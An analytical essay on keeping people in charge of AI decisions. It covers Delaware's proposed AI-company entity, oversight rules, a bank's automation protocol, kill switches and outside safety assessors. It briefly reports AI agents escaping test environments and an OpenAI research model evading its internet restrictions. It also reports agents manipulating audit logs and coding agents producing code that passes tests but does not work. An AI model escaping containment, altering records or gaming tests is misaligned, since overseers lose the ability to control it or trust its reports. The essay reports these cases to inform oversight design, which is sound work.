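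To help courts establish what a defendant knew or intended, the draft also presumes that an agent knows any fact it can derive from its training, and that it intends its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. Fasken notes that it is uncertain how these presumptions would work in practice. An agent built on a large language model can derive so many facts that a company might find it hard to show that its agent did not know something.

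#### The arguments on both sides

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, made the case for the proposal with John Nay, whose company Norm Ai sells legal AI. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), they argue that autonomous commerce is already possible and that a ban would fail. If this commerce has no lawful form in the United States, they expect it to move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. They argue that a legal entity would give victims a defendant with money, and that a supervised trial would give legislators evidence before they write permanent rules.

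The case for collecting evidence is reasonable, but the argument about going offshore is weaker. A business that wants to hide from courts has no reason to join a sandbox that requires it to name its owner and lock up capital. Other businesses can already use agents inside ordinary companies. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna has handled stock and prices and hired employees since April. The proposal's supporters also have their own interests. Delaware Public Media reports that the state paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September, and Fasken notes that company fees and taxes supply about a third of Delaware's revenue.

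Critics focus on the liability shield. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* quotes the law professor David Hoffman, who called the idea "a solution in search of a problem", and Christopher Bruner, who sees no overall plan for dealing with harm such companies could do. Another law professor, Andrew Baker, expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, told Delaware Public Media that the protection would encourage people to use riskier models. James Comer, the Republican who chairs the US House oversight committee, raised a similar concern in an October letter to the governor and asked for documents. Patibanda-Sanchez has replied to such criticism that the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

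Fasken argues that more capital would not solve the whole problem, because fear of paying damages is only part of what restrains people in business. Directors can also lose their jobs or reputations, or go to prison, and they have consciences. An AIC's owner would still have some of these reasons to be careful, but nobody making its daily decisions would.

Reports of AI agents escaping from test environments have made legislators more cautious. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, told WHYY that those were technical sandboxes and that Delaware's is a legal one: "The difference is like a firewall and a fire code." He is right that an escape from a sealed computer does not discredit a set of rules. But enforcing the rules depends on records that the agent cannot alter. The draft relies heavily on a log that the agent would write, and Fasken points to recent incidents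 in which agents manipulated records and audit logs.

#### Where the proposal stands

The published text dates from 2 June 2026 and has blanks for the bill's number and sponsor. Delaware Public Media reported on 30 October that the state's AI Commission still had questions, so nobody had sent the draft to the governor or the legislature. On 19 November, Quinn reported that the bill was still a draft. Legislators return in January 2027, and the bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it would impose a $1,000 annual tax on every AIC.

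### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even where organisations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and some demand that human involvement be meaningful. His argument has three steps:

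1. The evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight these policies ask of them.
2. The policies nevertheless reassure the public, so governments can adopt flawed or controversial algorithms that they would otherwise have to defend.
3. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court permitted a disputed sentencing tool partly because judges kept discretion over the sentence. Eric Loomis had objected that a judge sentenced him with the help of COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose maker kept its workings secret from both of them. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores, provided that they received written warnings about the scores' limits and did not let the scores determine the sentence.

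Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also have to provide evidence that they could do the job. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. Article 14 requires a supplier to make oversight possible, but it does not require anyone to show, before the system goes into use, that a particular bank's or ministry's staff can carry it out.

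The public review that Green proposes takes time, and the public may reject a good tool, as happened with Flint's pipe-finding software. Green also puts the burden of proof on the new system, while the human procedure it would replace may never have faced a similar test. An agency could compare the two, since a tool that makes fewer mistakes than tired officials has a strong claim to be appropriate. Companies have no voters to consult, so they would need another body, such as a regulator or a board committee, to play the public's part.

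Green's first step now looks too general. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override risk scores, and the law students who checked debt claims did better when an assistant pointed them to the relevant passage. But if oversight works in some settings and fails in others, that is more reason to ask an agency whether it works in its own. Nevada, for example, could have given its referees old unemployment claims with known errors and five minutes to review each. The number of errors they caught would have been better evidence for or against the plan than a rule that a referee must sign.

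## Checks inside the organisation and what they cost

Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it, and a company can require the same of its managers. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a procedure for this. The three work at an AI research lab run by the Spanish bank Santander, but the procedure is not official bank policy. They argue that companies usually judge automation by cost, speed and error rates, and so overlook slower losses, such as the knowledge lost when experienced staff leave.

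### The Santander protocol

An organisation applies the protocol before it commits to automating a role. An analyst answers a list of questions about the role, and fixed formulas turn the answers into four risk scores between 0 and 1. A language model may help describe the tasks or explain the result, but it has no part in the scoring, so the same answers always produce the same decision. The role then goes through six tests in order, and the first one it fails determines the outcome.

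| Test | What it measures | Passes if | If the role fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | The saving from automation | At least 15% | People keep the role |
| Tacit knowledge | Loss of judgement that nobody has written down | Below 0.70 | People keep the role |
| Resilience | Dependence on systems that may fail together | Below 0.70 | People keep the role |
| Regulatory exposure | Legal demands for human oversight, and the cost of restoring it | Below 0.70 | AI does the work and a person supervises |
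| Trust | Damage to relations with customers, the public and staff | Below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |
| Combined score | A weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | AI does the work and a person supervises |

With *K* for tacit knowledge, *R* for resilience, *L* for regulatory exposure and *T* for trust, the combined score is

0.30*K* + 0.25*R* + 0.30*L* + 0.15*T*.

A role that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes every gate, because 0.65 is below 0.70. Its combined score is 0.195 + 0.1625 + 0.195 + 0.0975 = 0.65, which is over the limit of 0.60, so a person has to supervise the AI. A role that scores 0.69 for tacit knowledge and 0.50 for everything else has a combined score of about 0.56, and the organisation may automate it. The combined test therefore identifies roles with several moderate risks that would each pass a separate limit.

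Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply the protocol to four simplified roles. Automation would halve the cost of each, so a company that looked only at cost would automate them all. Under the protocol, the company automates invoice entry, where no risk score exceeds 0.23. People still triage failures in the company's computer systems (a risk score of 0.82 for resilience), because there is no manual fallback and the company can tolerate only an hour's interruption. People also still review major software designs (0.80 for tacit knowledge), because most cases are exceptions and only a few employees understand them. AI may help coach managers (0.83 for trust), but a person stays in charge.

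These profiles show that the formulas distinguish between roles, but not that they do so correctly. The lab set the weights and thresholds by internal consensus in early 2026. It is now comparing the formulas' results with past automation decisions but has no findings yet. The lab also hasn't measured whether two analysts would fill in the form alike. If one analyst rates the effects on the brand and on staff morale each one point higher than another on the five-point scales, their trust scores will differ by about 0.09. One could get 0.66 and the other 0.75, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

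The order of the tests can also mean that greater regulatory exposure perversely reduces a person's authority. In one of the lab's examples, an adviser in a bank branch scores 0.90 for trust, so a person continues to decide. If the same role also scored 0.85 for regulatory exposure, it would fail that test first, and the AI would do the work under supervision. An organisation could avoid this by running every test and applying the strictest result.

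### Automation debt

A bank can automate a process one safe step at a time until nobody is able to run it by hand. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call this accumulation **automation debt**. They measure it by the share of the process, weighted by time, that the organisation has fully automated:

*ρ* = Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the average number of minutes that step *i* takes, and *a*ᵢ is 1 if the step is automated and 0 if it isn't. A value of 0.80 or more triggers a warning, unless regulation requires a person to take part in at least one step.

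Their example is a loan process with five steps of equal length: digitising documents, verifying the applicant's identity, fetching the credit record, scoring the risk and producing an offer. If the bank automates all five, *ρ* is 5/5, or 1.00, and the warning appears. If regulation requires a person to supervise the risk scoring, *ρ* falls to 4/5, or 0.80. That still meets the threshold for the warning, and only the legal requirement cancels it.

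This exception is a serious flaw because it applies even when the review is nominal. Suppose each automated step takes ten minutes and the legally required reviewer takes one minute to sign. Then *ρ* is 40/41, or 0.98, and no warning appears. If the bank voluntarily kept an underwriter who spent ten minutes on every file, *ρ* would be 0.80 and the warning would appear, because the law would not require the underwriter. The exception would be more useful if it depended on evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes.

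Weighting by time also gives little weight to important steps that are short. Approving the plant closure takes a moment, so automating the approval would barely change *ρ*.

### Which decisions to keep, and who owns them

The protocol doesn't test whether it is ethically acceptable for a machine to make the decision. A company could use the protocol to automate the choice of which employees to dismiss. If that task were well documented, easy to do by hand in an emergency, lightly regulated and invisible to customers, it would score low on all four risks. Raising the rating for staff morale from the lowest to the highest would add only 0.13 to the trust score. The form has a space for stakeholders' concerns, but nothing an analyst writes there affects the result.

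An organisation can settle the ethical question first by keeping a **written list of retained decisions**. The manufacturer's list might state that the board decides on closures, that an agent may forecast and draft, and that the directors must frame the question themselves. The list helps limit automation creep because anyone who wants to hand over a listed decision has to propose it openly. It should be short, since a board that insists on approving hundreds of items will soon approve them without reading them.

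The list's weakness is that it records only formal authority. UnitedHealth's promise about who would make claim decisions had the same weakness. Each entry therefore needs evidence, such as how often the people responsible changed the machine's proposal and what they knew when they approved it.

Each retained decision, and each system that feeds into it, also needs a **named owner**. Otherwise a warning can reach several people without any of them acting on it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes a September 2026 case in which a research model at OpenAI got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, after what OpenAI called "confusion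 around whether it should have been stopped". It is unclear from the article who had the authority to decide. A named person with clear authority would probably have ended the confusion sooner.

Naming an owner isn't enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do it, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. An owner who lacks the power or the knowledge is in Elish's moral crumple zone.

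### Forming a view before seeing the machine's

Software can hide the machine's answer until reviewers have recorded an independent judgement, so that they don't look only for reasons to accept it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that forced people to think, for example by making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people liked the most effective ones least. Managers who choose software by user satisfaction could therefore remove the feature that keeps users alert.

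This check takes a lot of time because the reviewer has to do the work as well as inspect it. A loan officer with six minutes per file can record little more than a guess. A board makes few strategic decisions, so it has time for the check. Each director could write half a page on the plant closure before the agent's ranking arrives, and the company secretary could keep the notes. If every director then switched to the agent's position, the board would at least know that this had happened and could ask why.

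If the bank asks for written reasons for every disagreement but only for a random sample of agreements, agreeing still takes less work on average. The bank could remove this difference by choosing files at random before anyone opens them and requiring a reason for only those files, whatever the officer decides. Some overrides would then go unexplained, so auditors would need to examine those separately.

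Reasons are also easy to fake, especially now that a language model can write a plausible paragraph in seconds. Faking them would be harder if the officer had to cite something relevant in the file that the system's advice did not mention. This remedy is based on reasoning about incentives, so a bank that adopts it should test whether officers who write such reasons catch more mistakes.

### Time, planted errors and practice

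Reviewers with too much to check either skim or take shortcuts. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. Faas and colleagues recorded how people experienced the task, so the workshops are weak evidence about which approach catches the most errors.

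*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of AI coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. One shortcut was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct, although other studies have found agents producing code that passes its tests but does not work. The developers also did useful work before the agent produced anything, by restricting what it could do and planning the task with it. A limit on workload should leave time for this preparation too.

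**A workload limit** would be expensive for the bank if it applied to every loan. An officer who spent 20 minutes on each file instead of six could review about 22 a day, so the bank would need 27 officers instead of eight for its 600 daily files. If its directors openly let the system decide the 400 smallest loans, nine officers could review the other 200.

To check whether the officers are paying attention, the bank can plant **sentinel cases**, which are files with deliberate errors. Airport software has long done something similar by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. With ten planted errors a day among the 200 files, the bank would have 50 results after a week. If the officers caught 40 of them, their detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 67 and 89 per cent. That is precise enough to show whether the team has stopped reading, but not to rank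 the nine officers individually. OpenAI tests its own containment measures in a comparable way. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or escape other security boundaries.

**Practice without the tool** protects the skill that all these checks depend on. If officers decided one file in a hundred by hand, at the old pace of 75 minutes each, the six files a day would occupy one officer full time. To protect applicants from officers' mistakes, the bank can compare the officer's answer with the system's before it replies, and have a second officer look at any file where they differ. The Polish colonoscopy study did not test how much practice would have prevented the doctors' decline, so one file in a hundred is a guess that the bank should adjust if its officers get worse.

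### The power to stop the system

A reviewer who sees that a system has gone wrong may be unable to halt it, or may have to ask the faulty system to halt itself. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a tool it built to deal with this problem. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that every research job receives an identity number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number still has permission. Once a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room blocks all its further requests, and the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself breaks down, it blocks requests from every job.

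The design is sound in that it doesn't rely on the job responding to a stop command. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the job's program may continue to run, but without new output from the model. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring system gives the instruction. In September the monitoring system raised the alarm, and much of the delay seems to have come from people who were unsure what to do. Control Room can make an automatic stop more dependable, but staff still need a rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the tool or how many stops were false alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether staff are too slow or too quick to use it.

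Stopping a system is also harder when an organisation depends on it. If the bank halted its loan system, its nine officers could decide 54 files a day by hand, and the backlog would grow by nearly 550 a day. A manager facing that backlog has a strong reason to hope the fault is minor. The bank can make stopping easier by deciding beforehand which loans officers will handle first and how long the others can wait. Refusing all requests when the control system fails is a sensible default for research, but it could be dangerous in a hospital, where patients may be harmed if a working system suddenly stops responding.

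### Outside assessors

All these checks leave the organisation judging itself. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. METR's staff have office space and company computers, but may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other assessors get less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

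Some evidence suggests that such reviews have an effect. METR (2026) had earlier examined part of Anthropic's February risk report, and in its updated review it expected the company to revise the public version.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and another, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Critics say the arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees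 and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's account of the terms for publishing what OpenAI employees say. Apollo may publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes it difficult to report an undocumented worry that staff share. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

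Both companies choose their own assessors. An assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports concern about unequal power and conflicts of interest. Even a fully independent assessor has imperfect methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings where researchers obtained them.

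An ordinary company has an easier task, because its assessor can test one decision process instead of a general-purpose model. At the bank, the assessor could plant the sentinel cases and run the blind comparisons, so the managers who bought the system do not also grade it. A board committee should appoint the assessor for the same reason.

### What the largest companies disclose

Outsiders can see little of these internal checks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied what companies say publicly about the risks of AI. They sampled the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900, and examined 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. They recorded whether each company acknowledged each of 24 risks, including "loss of human agency", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce human control.

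| What companies acknowledged | 100 largest | Estimate for the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| No AI risk at all | 32% | 62% |
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |

The 0.4 per cent figure comes from four companies, all among the 100 largest and all in the information sector. None of the 100 companies sampled from lower in the ranking acknowledged the risk. With a sample that size, the true share among lower-ranked companies could be as high as about 3 per cent, which is still very low. In a related survey, AI experts rated the responsibility that companies deploying AI have for dealing with this risk at 4.2 out of 5.

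A company may have controls that it does not report. About half the chief executives in Dataiku's survey said they required human approval for business-critical decisions, and a company can follow such a rule without describing it as a response to a risk. Saeri and colleagues also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure against AI risks, but rarely linked it to a particular risk. If a company reports only that it has an "AI ethics committee", readers cannot tell whether the committee has ever stopped the company from handing a decision to a machine. The documents also date from early 2026 or before, and the sample leaves out unlisted companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic.

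Saeri and colleagues want companies to report which risks they face and which measures address them. They are optimistic because of research on climate reporting, which found that after Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. Human control is harder to report than emissions, because it has no natural unit and companies can easily claim to have it. A company could still publish the list of decisions it reserves for people, the share of planted errors that people caught, and the share of proposals they changed.

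### What it costs to keep people in charge

OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow down its releases. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that automated monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. That figure does not include the cost of human review.

Organisations most easily overlook the harm that checks do when they make decisions worse. Suppose the bank's system is wrong on 3 per cent of files, while officers working alone are wrong on 8 per cent. If officers decided all 600 files by hand, they would make 48 mistakes a day instead of 18. Over a year of 250 working days, that is 7,500 extra mistakes, each of which may deny a sound firm its loan or give money to a failing one. The bank would also have to employ 100 officers to do this work.

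Sampling provides much of the protection for far less money. Suppose an update raises the system's error rate from 3 to 15 per cent, which adds 72 wrong decisions a day. Officers decide six files by hand each day, and if their mistakes are unrelated to the system's, they will go from disagreeing with it on about one file in ten to about one in five. The bank would probably notice within a month, after roughly 1,400 extra mistakes. Without any check, there could be 18,000 in a year. One officer's salary is a small price for avoiding most of those mistakes, but paying a hundred officers to make less accurate decisions would be hard to defend. The same reasoning would not justify letting a machine dismiss employees if the objection to that does not depend on accuracy.

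The main cost of checking a strategic decision is delay rather than salaries. If closing the plant would save 40 million euros a year, each month of further inquiry costs the manufacturer at most about 3.3 million. If a mistaken closure would lose it 100 million, the extra month is worth its cost as long as it reduces the chance of that mistake by a little over three percentage points. Visiting the sister plant or questioning the estimate for the refit might well achieve this. Spending the month rereading the agent's ranking would cost just as much but would be unlikely to tell the directors anything that could change their decision.
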